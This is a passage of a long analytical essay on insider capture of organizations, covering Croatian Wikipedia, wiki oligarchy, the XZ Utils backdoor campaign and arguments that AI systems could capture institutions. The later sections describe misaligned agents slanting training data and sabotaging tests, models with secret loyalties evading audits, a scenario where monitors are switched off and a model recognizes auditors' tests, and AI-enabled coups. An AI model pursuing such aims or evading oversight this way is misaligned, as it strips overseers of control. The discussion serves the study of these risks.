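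The expert put much of the blame on the decision to split the language into national editions. Editors had sorted themselves by political outlook, so the new communities lost people who would have argued with them. The expert therefore recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging again. A senior Foundation official, Jan Eissfeldt, told Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood the risks of separate editions.

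### Why only the Croatian edition

Kharazian and colleagues thought the split couldn't be the whole explanation, because all the national editions had gone through it and only one had lost control of its own government. They interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian and one on the English, and the other five held roles across many editions. Nobody in the sample worked mainly on the Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian editions, so the study relies on people from neighboring editions and on published statistics for those two.

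| Edition | Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | Devices used to read it, monthly average since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million |

The study attributes the capture to three conditions that occurred together only on Croatian Wikipedia. The first is that the edition was worth capturing, because it had a large audience and a community that found nationalist stories appealing. The Serbian edition also had both. The Bosnian edition was small, and interviewees described the Serbo-Croatian one as a refuge for people who were tired of nationalism or banned elsewhere.

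The Serbian and Croatian editions differed in how easily newcomers could gain power. A founder of the Serbian edition said that, early on, he made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This seems to have given the edition many administrators who disagreed with one another, and one editor put the balance between liberals and right-wingers at about 50-50. It could also have let a hostile group take control within months. On the Croatian edition, newcomers gained power only if they knew the right people.

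The third condition was a lack of formal rules and outside connections. The Serbian edition had a procedure for removing administrators, and it limited voting in administrator elections to accounts that were at least three months old and had enough recent edits, which made sockpuppets harder to use. An organized local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, didn't control articles, but its work drew attention to the edition from elsewhere in the movement. The Croatian page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, months after the group had lost power.

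The missing rules could be a result of the capture as well as a cause. Administrators with unlimited powers have little reason to write a procedure for their own removal. The early policy on newcomers is better evidence of a cause because it came before anyone had control, but the evidence for it is largely what one Serbian founder remembered almost twenty years later.

Size is another possible explanation. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian about 4.9 million. If Croatian speakers had edited at the Serbian rate, their edition would have had about 213 active editors instead of 181. Most of the gap in the table therefore reflects population, and the hostile atmosphere explains at most a modest part. A smaller community may also be easier to take over for reasons unrelated to its rules.

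With so few cases, researchers can't separate these explanations. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were not as attractive as targets as the Croatian one, so comparing them with it shows little about governance. The other two editions differed from each other in size, early leadership, rules, political balance and outside ties. Most interviewees regarded the capture as a disaster, and two former Croatian administrators didn't reply to the researchers. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, though they checked the interviews against machine translations of the editions' discussion pages.

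More recent events make the Serbian edition look less healthy. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Three more administrators then gave up their powers. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but the Foundation gave no public reason for the bans. An experienced editor told the reporters that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and didn't seem to have acted together. If so, this wasn't a second Croatian case, but "resilient" may still be too strong a word for the edition with which Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian one.

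Other Wikipedia editions besides the Croatian one have faced such accusations. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made in private chat groups, and by July 2019 one administrator had lost the position. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition after an investigation into what it called infiltration.

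### Oligarchy in 683 wikis

A takeover as complete as the Croatian one is unusual, but a milder concentration of power may be normal. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) used the records of wikis, websites that their readers can edit, to test Michels's claim that growing organizations come under the control of a few. They started with all 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects such as television shows, video games and cities, and kept the 1 percent with the most contributors. After they dropped those with damaged data, 683 remained. The records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010, more than 33 million.

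They looked for three signs of oligarchy as the number of people who had ever contributed to a wiki grew:

- The wiki appoints new administrators less often.
- Administrators make more of the edits to the pages where the community sets its policies.
- Administrators more often undo the work of experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill left out newcomers and people whose edits others often rejected, so as not to count the removal of spam and vandalism.

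Shaw and Hill found all three effects. Other things being equal, a wiki with twice as many contributors had about 14 percent lower odds of appointing an administrator in a given week. The effects on administrators' policy edits and on reversals were tiny, and Shaw and Hill acknowledge that they amount to fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki. They write that a 1 percent increase in contributors goes with 3 percent more policy edits by administrators and 5 percent more reversals, but their coefficients imply that even a doubling of contributors goes with increases of only about 2 and 3 percent.

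The study's measure of growth also includes everyone who ever made an edit, even those who left years ago. The analysis holds the number of active editors constant, so a "larger" wiki is partly one with more former members. Such a wiki may appoint few administrators because it already has enough. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, appointed none after late 2005, although its number of contributors kept increasing until 2010. We can't tell from the counts whether anyone there wanted the job and couldn't get it.

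Konieczny (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier study, *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*. He traced how Wikipedia developed its policy on verifying facts and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. He studied one policy in depth, while Shaw and Hill measured averages across hundreds of sites and noted that some of their wikis were much more democratic than others. Shaw and Hill's results support a weak tendency toward oligarchy rather than the iron law Michels proposed.

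### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

In many software projects, a maintainer decides without a vote which changes go into the program, and publishes new versions. Users who install the updates rely on that person's judgment. XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing data, comes with many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby.

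In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That October, Tan sent XZ Utils a small, harmless improvement, then sent more. In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's latest contribution was taking too long to be accepted. In May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related version of the program. Collin, the project's maintainer, apologized for being slow. He said Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in the future.

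The pressure continued in June, when Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but had long-term mental health problems and was doing the work for free. Ens expressed sympathy, told him to recognize his limits, and suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer.

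Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, and many investigators suspect that whoever controlled Tan's account also controlled theirs. Nobody has proved this or publicly established who Tan was. The complaints worked partly because they were accurate. Collin was overworked, contributions waited for months, and Tan was the only person offering much help.

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the XZ Utils code directly. In March 2023 Tan published a new version for the first time and became the main contact for a Google service that tests software for faults, so its warnings about the code would now go to Tan. In early 2024 Tan moved the project's web page to a place that Tan could edit. Collin still had formal authority over the project, but much of the real authority had passed to Tan, who prepared the releases.

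Jia Tan used maintainer access to the XZ Utils software in February 2024 to publish a version with a back door, a secret way into computers that ran it. Tan and other accounts then urged the makers of Linux systems to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, discovered the back door by chance that March. While measuring a database's speed, he noticed that remote logins to his test machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and announced his discovery on March 29, before the compromised version had spread much beyond test editions of Linux. Collin had kept control of the project's main website and his own copy of the code, so he could remove Tan and resume the work.

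### Changing the voters or doing the work

The Croatian administrators had to keep winning votes, while Tan had to persuade one tired man. These two ways of gaining control produce very different warning signs.

The group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia removed voters by blocking editors, but each blocked editor had a grievance and could describe it elsewhere on the internet. As a result, complaints about the edition began early and are plentiful. The group survived them because its members held the posts with the power to act on complaints. One decision by people outside the edition did more to dislodge the group than years of bad publicity.

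People welcome someone who takes over neglected work. Tan's contributions were useful, and no one lost a vote or a job because of them. Before the back door was discovered, most people had no stronger complaint to make about Tan than that some rude strangers seemed to be on the same side. But Tan had no faction to offer protection after the discovery, and within days lost a position that had taken more than two years to build.

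The routes can also overlap. The second generation of Croatian administrators got their chance when the founders lost interest, and they would have found it harder to fill the community with friends if it had had several active bureaucrats.

Honest volunteers often take over neglected projects, and maintainers are usually right to be grateful. Tan's first year would have looked much the same if Tan had been honest. A few weeks after Freund's discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports projects in the programming language JavaScript, reported that it had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project to which they had contributed little. The foundation refused, which was much easier because they had not first done years of useful work, as Tan had.

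The mailing list on which Kumar and Ens pressed Collin was public. Anyone could have noticed that two people with no history in the project wanted the same thing in the same month, but few people read the mailing list of a compression tool. The edits on Croatian Wikipedia were also public, and many people read them.

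## The argument that AI systems could capture organizations from inside

Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils by doing work that its tired maintainer was glad to hand over. AI systems now offer many organizations similar help, and several writers argue that systems doing an organization's paperwork could end up controlling it, as a club secretary can. Their argument has five steps, and some have much better support than others.

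| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Organizations give AI systems the work of screening, drafting, record-keeping and advising | Observed at AI companies, mostly for technical work |
| Whoever does this work gains real authority | Observed with people, inferred for AI |
| Copies of one model do the work in many offices at once | Large numbers of agents observed at AI companies; shared errors inferred |
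| A model with aims of its own, or a hidden master, uses its position to advance them | Assumed |
| The change gets harder to reverse as staff leave and skills disappear | Inferred |

Writers who accept most of these steps disagree about who would benefit. In one version, the AI pursues its own aims. In another, it serves a person, openly or secretly. A third version omits the fourth step, because people might lose control without anyone trying to take it.

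### Evidence for the five steps

The best figures on delegation come from companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects what these companies have disclosed. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

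AI systems also do most of the checking. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, as possibly harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50 of them, or one for every one to two million transcripts overall. Most of the rest are probably routine, but the people in charge see only what the filters pass on, much as a board sees only the papers its secretary sends.

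People still make the biggest decisions, such as the direction of research and whether to release a model. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that decisions about safety and release are increasingly passing to agents. The figure doesn't show that, because an agent can lead a research project without having any say in what the company releases.

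Delegation tends to spread because people become the slowest part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 90 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The project now takes 19 days, ten of them human work. Halving those ten days would once have shortened the project by 5 percent, but now shortens it by 26 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. A company racing its rivals will find it hard to leave people in charge of the slow parts. A hospital or town council has less reason to hurry, so the AI companies' figures may be a poor guide to how fast other organizations will delegate.

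The second step relies on the findings in earlier sections about people who prepare other people's decisions. An AI system that does the same work would probably gain similar influence wherever people approve its output without checking it. Some of this already happens at AI companies, which have reported that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand".

An AI system could gain considerable influence over an organization by screening job applicants. Suppose a company asks one to choose five candidates from every hundred applicants for a management job. If thirty of the hundred favor some policy, a fair shortlist would usually include one or two of them. If the system puts four on every list, a manager who ignores the policy when choosing will still appoint a supporter 80 percent of the time. If 30 percent of managers favor the policy at the start and a fifth of the posts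 fall vacant each year, its supporters will have a majority in the third year, even though managers made every appointment themselves. But the system must be able to tell who supports the policy. Anyone who compared a few shortlists with the full set of applications could also notice the bias, because a fair process would put four or more supporters on a list only about 3 percent of the time.

The third step matters because checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. If three offices independently check a misleading figure and each misses it one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all use copies of one model that misreads the figure in the same way, all three could miss it one time in ten. Copies with different files and instructions won't always make the same mistake, so the true rate is probably between the two.

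The fourth step is an assumption about what some AI system would do. Developers can't rule it out, because they don't yet have a reliable method of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from the industry that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". But unintended aims might also be small or muddled. A system that aims only to score well on its current task has no obvious reason to spend years steering a company.

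The fifth step follows from Aghion and Tirole's formula for real authority if supervisors lose their skills. Suppose an AI system is informed about 90 percent of questions and its supervisors about 40 percent. The system has real authority where it is informed and they are not, which is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent of questions. If experienced staff leave and the supervisors' figure falls to 10 percent, the system's share rises to 81 percent. An organization can prevent this by keeping people in practice, but it has to pay them to do work that a machine does more cheaply.

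### An AI with aims of its own

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can itself decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, whereas people decide what a printing press prints. He expects AI agents to make such decisions in banks, companies, universities and armies.

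Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, a summary of Harari's 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford, describes AIs as "native bureaucrats" because they can remember laws and transactions far better than people can. According to the summary, Harari answered critics who think AI is powerful only in narrow, artificial settings such as chess. He replied that human intelligence also depends on settings that took a very long time to build. Bankers and lawyers, for instance, owe their influence to bureaucracy rather than physical skill. He thinks advanced AI systems are more likely to settle into existing bureaucracies than to rebel against them.

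Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, and that an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian government. Svolik's count of fallen dictators partly supports him, but popular uprisings and public pressure removed about a fifth of them, so the public has mattered more recently than Harari's example of the Roman emperors suggests.

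The generals and governors who overthrew emperors usually had ambitions of their own. Harari explains well why an AI system might get the opportunity to take control, but he gives much less reason to think it would try.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a more specific danger inside AI companies, where AI systems already generate and filter the data used to train new models. A misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could slant this data to give the next model similar aims. It could also sabotage the tests that should reveal the problem. The company would then trust the new model with more work, including training its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". It resembles a leader filling posts with followers, except that the agent helps to choose its own replacement.

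If agents also set research priorities, they could favor designs that people find hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. Such choices would be harder to recognize as sabotage than bad code, because competent researchers often disagree about priorities. The full cycle remains hypothetical, and would require each model to pass its unintended aims on to the next while developers tried to train those aims out.

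### An AI that serves a person

The ambition to capture an organization can come from a person whom the AI serves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, carry them out slowly or report them. A leader who replaced these people with obedient AI systems would remove that restraint.

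In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the change. The president now has AI subordinates that never object, possibly even in bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labor also lets him use legal powers that the government never had enough staff to exercise. For example, he can enforce minor rules against his opponents while ignoring the same offenses by his friends.

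AI deputies would also ease the trade-off in Egorov and Sonin's model, where a ruler picks mediocre deputies because able ones know when to betray him. An AI deputy could be both able and loyal, but the ruler would need to be sure of its loyalty.

Many of Forethought's other scenarios are coups by force, involving robot soldiers, hacked weapons or secretly built drones. One scenario falls between a coup by force and capture from inside. Most officers in an army use the same AI adviser, and a group of plotters hacks it. They use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so nobody resists. The plotters need very few allies because they control what the other officers believe about one another. Officers who could still call colleagues they trusted would be harder to fool.

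Davidson and his coauthors wrote in April 2025 that all these risks depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. They meant systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Slanting the advice in one company is a smaller task than taking over a state, and a dishonest manager might be able to do it with much less capable AI.

Opponents can protest against a loyalty that is open. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, are more concerned with models that advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. People can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and these loyalties can escape black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only what the model does. Kwon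 and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That case shows that a commercial model can give one person's views special weight, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this, and people did find out. Hiding a loyalty would be harder if auditors could examine the model's training data and internal workings.

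*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner's 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes such a capture. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. AI agents do most of the company's research, and other AI systems monitor them. Over about a month, he collects administrative permissions, then uses a spy investigation as a pretext to get the remaining access from a few submissive employees. With the monitors switched off, copies of an AI model that never refuses his requests retrain the company's other models to secretly serve him.

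The government later creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late, because the committee takes advice from the model he has corrupted. When some members consider taking more power for themselves, the model exaggerates the risks and persuades them not to. Rival companies audit the next model and find nothing, because it recognizes their tests. The chief executive eventually becomes an adviser to the president and replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, leaving the president with formal authority but no real part in decisions.

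The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AI systems don't take over for themselves first. For someone who puts the chance of such an AI takeover at 25 percent, the overall range is 1.5 to 15 percent. The guesses are about dictatorship and don't cover how often someone might capture a single company or ministry. The range is wide, and there is no record of similar past events from which to calculate the chance.

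The scenario also needs several things to be true at once. One company must be well ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive must want power badly enough to seize it. Developers must be able to give an AI the goals they intend, but have no reliable way, nor must anyone else, to check what goals it has. The scenario's introduction acknowledges that the last two conditions are in tension. If nobody can check the model's goals, the chief executive can't tell whether it is loyal to him or merely using him. This might deter a cautious person, but a reckless one could go ahead and end up controlled by an AI with its own aims.

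### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of institutions even if no person or AI system schemed to take it. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper, and governments would replace officials because it was faster. Each decision could be reasonable on its own. But states have to take people into account partly because people do the state's work, and states would have less reason to do so once machines did that work.

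Harari's account of Facebook in Myanmar supports this version better than it supports his own. According to the interview published by Spotmedia, Facebook set its algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and trial and error led them to promote hatred and outrage, which did this best. Facebook estimated in its research that automatic play accounted for 53 percent of all videos watched in Myanmar. In effect, the algorithms had taken over an editor's control of the agenda. Harari says the material they spread contributed to the violence against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. The algorithms were following the goal the company had given them, so the result could occur without anyone intending it.

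Dependence on AI could leave members unable to reverse a change by the rules, as capture from inside does, although it isn't strictly capture because no insider gains control. If nobody in a town's planning office remembers how to assess an application without the AI, the council may be unable to stop using it even after voting to do so. Michels described a similar dependence on paid experts among union members, although the officials in his account gained from it.

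Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only forces that make the problem worse, and that the people in them slide toward disaster without organizing against it. He argues that real workers, voters and politicians respond to what they expect a technology to do, often before it happens. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or influence may start a major conflict well before AI could do so, and change how far organizations adopt it.

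Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not correct one another, because the economy, culture and the state could lose human influence together. A government that depends less on its citizens' work may also be less inclined to protect them from companies that no longer employ them. This argument is strongest for a late stage, when most of the change has happened. Early on, the people affected can still strike, and politicians still need their votes. But Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo. His objection makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't show that the opposition would win.

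### How AI systems differ from human insiders

Stalin could vote in the Politburo, and Allen Wu held Arm China's official seal, but an AI system has no seat on a committee and usually no right to sign anything. It has to act through people who accept its advice, or through permissions that someone has given it to send payments or change records. Revoking those permissions could be much simpler than removing an official who has a term of office and can contest the removal legally.

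AI systems also can't offer anyone a career, unlike Stalin's secretariat and Somyurek's faction. A manager who got her job through an AI's shortlist probably doesn't know what the system did for her and has no reason to expect help from it later, so she might vote against its interests. An AI acting alone would therefore gain much less influence from controlling appointments. If it serves a person, that person can make the promises and threats while the AI does the paperwork.

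An AI is also at a disadvantage because a company can keep every document the AI reads and every message it sends, whereas historians can only guess what Stalin told his deputies in private. But anyone could look at Jia Tan's work too, and that didn't help until someone had a reason to look. At Anthropic's rate of review, probably no person would read a misleading piece of advice unless an automated monitor flagged it.

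Developers can retrain or replace a model, and they may be able to do so for every customer at once. This makes slow capture difficult. The Southern Baptist conservatives needed about a decade, and although an AI need not retire, developers often replace their models within months. To carry out a long plan, an AI would have to pass its aims to later models or find a way to stay in use. However, an organization has no reason to ask for a replacement until it knows that something is wrong.

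AI systems can read much more than human staff can. Stalin's personnel department was too overloaded to study most of the people it assigned. An AI system could read every personnel file, compare each official's past statements and recommend a post for everyone. A leader who used it to select officials for loyalty would still have to judge whether its predictions were accurate.

Copies of an AI model also avoid some of the risks of exposure that human conspirators face. If 20 people join a plot and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, the plot has only about a 36 percent chance of staying secret. Copies don't need to recruit one another, and they may all behave alike without exchanging a message. But an investigator who caught one copy could test the same model a thousand times in private, which isn't possible with a human conspirator.

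### Whether rivals and institutions would stop it

Harari himself makes a good case that dispersed power would protect a country like the United States. An AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. It would have to fool many people who distrust one another and have different interests and sources of information, and some would gain from exposing the president's mistakes.

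The number of institutions matters less than their independence. The Soviet party had committees in every province, but their secretaries all depended on officials in Moscow. If legislators, judges and journalists all relied on one model to summarize documents and check facts, they could receive the same slanted account while believing they had checked it separately. They would still have human sources and opponents eager to correct them, so complete agreement seems unlikely. An ordinary company has less protection because its chief executive may depend on a handful of advisers, making it more like Harari's dictatorship than his democracy.

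Rival AI models could provide some of this independence. Someone has to put a secret loyalty into a model, so a competitor's model probably won't have the same one. An organization could give both models the same question and investigate when their answers differ. AI Futures Project accepts that a takeover becomes harder when several developers stay close in capability. This check works less well against unintended aims, since companies that train models in similar ways may produce similar faults. It could also fail if one company moved far ahead, because weaker models might be unable to interpret what the stronger one was doing. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise. By April 2025, only three companies had ever led the ranking on one demanding science test.

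Sceptics can also point out that an AI that has to stay hidden can't exert much influence. Suppose a proposal has 60 percent support, and slanted briefings persuade one supporter in 20 to change sides. It still passes with 57 percent. In an election or a budget fight, many other people are trying to influence the same voters, and most of them can do it openly. Subtle influence would decide only the close contests, and the manipulator might not know in advance which contests would be close.

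This is a strong argument about big public contests, but much of the power described in earlier sections came from decisions that hardly anyone contested. Few people in the rowing club cared who sat on the committee. Most appointments by Stalin's secretariat didn't provoke a fight in the Politburo. An AI system that screened applicants or drafted routine decisions would seldom face an organized opponent, and small advantages could add up over thousands of cases.

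However, the more often a system favored one side, the easier the bias would be to detect. In the Electrical Trades Union, head office could have defended almost any single disqualification, but not the pattern across the branches. Byrne's lawyers could show that pattern because they had the branch results. But a job applicant rejected by an AI system doesn't know who else was rejected, and usually has no reason to ask.

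## Tests and deployments of AI systems in administrative roles

Researchers can test how an AI system screens job applicants by showing it thousands of paired applications that differ in one respect and counting which ones it picks. A rejected applicant can't make this comparison because she can't see the other applications. Researchers can also place the system in a simulated office, or let it run a small real business, and observe how it handles records and whose instructions it follows.

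### Appointments: experiments on screening

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on how language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) choose between texts. The experiment used human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, but no job applicants. Five models wrote their own descriptions of the same items. The models were then shown pairs of descriptions, one by a person and one by a model, and chose which item to recommend. They saw each pair in both orders. Human judges also chose between the descriptions, without knowing who had written them, but only for texts by two OpenAI models.

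| Item, and the model that described it | How often models chose the model's text | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, people mostly preferred the human-written version, which suggests that the models didn't favor model-written texts simply because those texts were better. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough, and the smaller gaps between people's and models' preferences may not mean much.

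*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favor their own writing in job applications. The study used 2,245 real CVs written before AI writing tools became common. Various models rewrote the short summary at the top of each CV, using the facts in the rest of it. A model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person and judged which was stronger.

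Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models still showed a bias of 67 to 82 percent. The bias is the gap between the two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82 percent means that it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times. Two smaller models had biases of 28 and 12 percent.

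Because the adjustment might have missed something that made the models' summaries better, Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare summaries. The three models they checked this way still favored their own summaries when the human judges thought the human-written ones were better.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. A model chose four CVs from a pool of ten, five with human summaries and five with summaries it had written. CVs with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere they use "more likely" for a gap in percentage points, and if they do so here, the relative advantage is larger than 23 to 60 percent. The simulation also includes each person twice, once with each summary, which real employers don't do.

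Simple changes reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary lowered its bias from 82 to 61 percent. Letting two small models with little bias vote alongside it lowered the bias to 30 percent.

### A shared taste and its effects

An employer probably can't correct for a model's preference for machine-written text by getting a second opinion from another company's model, because the models tested shared that preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 choices from the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Models chose their own texts only about two percentage points more often than expected from how often all the models chose those texts, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points, so any favoritism toward a model's own writing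 was small compared with the shared preference for machine-written text.

Xu and colleagues also found that models favored their own summaries less consistently when another model wrote the alternative than when a person did. GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to its own. Models from different companies may therefore give an employer less independent advice than one would expect.

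Applicants now use AI too, so a screener may mostly see machine-written applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested this with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. The top-rated model's letters scored 0.45 points above average when the screeners were given only the letter, but the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points when they were also given the CV. When the screeners were given only CVs, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

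In the worst combination, the strong candidates all used a small free model and the moderate ones all used a better-liked model. About two of the 25 strong candidates lost their interview places because of the writing tool. Roughly two others would have lost theirs once the screener read the letters, even if everybody had used the same tool. The tool's effect is far smaller than the bias Xu and colleagues found, but the studies don't conflict, because Pagan and colleagues didn't include any letters written by people.

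Pagan and colleagues traced most of the differences to ordinary features of the letters. For example, all nine screeners favored letters that stayed close in meaning to the job advertisement, and some writing models stayed closer to it than others. Żatuchin cites research suggesting that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A screener can therefore favor one group for years without intending to or gaining from it, and without anyone having chosen that group.

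Because the bias is unintended, it is also less useful to anyone who wants control. People who happen to use the same writing tool don't form a faction, and they owe the screener nothing. The bias would be more useful for gaining control if it favored people who would later give AI systems more power.

### Screening out skeptics

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether job candidates' attitudes to AI affect which ones language models choose. They had a model rewrite the introduction to each of 566 real CVs in four ways. The candidate trusted AI in the first version, used it without expressing trust or distrust in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. In the fourth, the candidate was familiar with AI but skeptical of it, and wanted people to verify its work and keep the final decision. Seven models then chose between versions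 of the same CV.

All seven models preferred the trusting candidate to the skeptical one, by margins of 42 to 81 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest margin, choosing the trusting candidate about nine times in ten. Every model also preferred the candidate who didn't mention AI to the skeptic, though some only slightly. Expressing trust did not consistently help, since some models preferred the neutral user to the enthusiast.

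Some employers may want staff who are keen on AI, so the preference isn't always unfair. Attitudes to AI also mattered less than differences in qualifications when Mao and colleagues compared different people instead of versions of one person.

Researchers simulated company boards with GPT-4o and assigned the same attitude to AI to every member of a board. The boards voted on 154 proposals. Some were sound, while others contained a fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that didn't add up.

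| Attitude of the simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Uses AI, neutral about it | 100% | 77.0% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Skeptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The largest difference is between the skeptics and everyone else, and the screeners rejected skeptics most consistently. The trusting and neutral boards were also especially willing to approve flawed proposals that would transfer executive decisions to AI agents. Together, the two experiments suggest that the circular flow of power could arise without anyone planning it: AI screeners pass over skeptics, the people they select hand more decisions to AI, and those decisions may include more of the screening.

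The evidence for the second half of this loop is weak. The board members were copies of one model playing an assigned attitude, so the experiment may mainly show that GPT-4o approves more when told to trust AI. Human directors who admire AI can still check the company's finances, and a few expensive mistakes might make them more cautious. Nobody has shown that companies using AI screeners end up with more trusting boards.

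### Appointments: what employers do now

Surveys of employers disagree about how common AI screening is. *The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,900 human-resources professionals by the American association SHRM. According to SHRM, 27 percent of organizations use AI in recruiting, and sorting CVs is among the most common uses. Large organizations are much more likely than small ones to use AI for personnel work in general.

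Companies that sell hiring software report much higher figures. iCIMS (2026), working with a research firm, surveyed more than 400 American recruiters and hiring managers and found that 69 percent of companies used AI somewhere in hiring, most commonly for screening, though only 18 percent used it broadly. Greenhouse, another software company, later surveyed 1,347 recruiters and managers in five countries. TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that this survey put the use of AI in hiring at 79 percent, typically to filter applications. Both companies benefit if employers believe everybody is buying such tools, and their surveys may reach the firms most likely to buy them. The SHRM figure is probably a better guide to ordinary employers.

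The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), which covers the Greenhouse survey, reports that AI filters now reject most of the applications that don't reach an interview. About 41 percent of the recruiters surveyed already used AI to conduct interviews. Just under half said they were bringing people in at an earlier stage to monitor the AI's decisions.

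In the iCIMS survey, 58 percent of organizations said that a recruiter's judgment overrides the AI's recommendation when the two conflict. But a recruiter can overrule a rejection only if she knows about it, so one who reads only the applications that the filter passes has almost no say over which ones it rejects.

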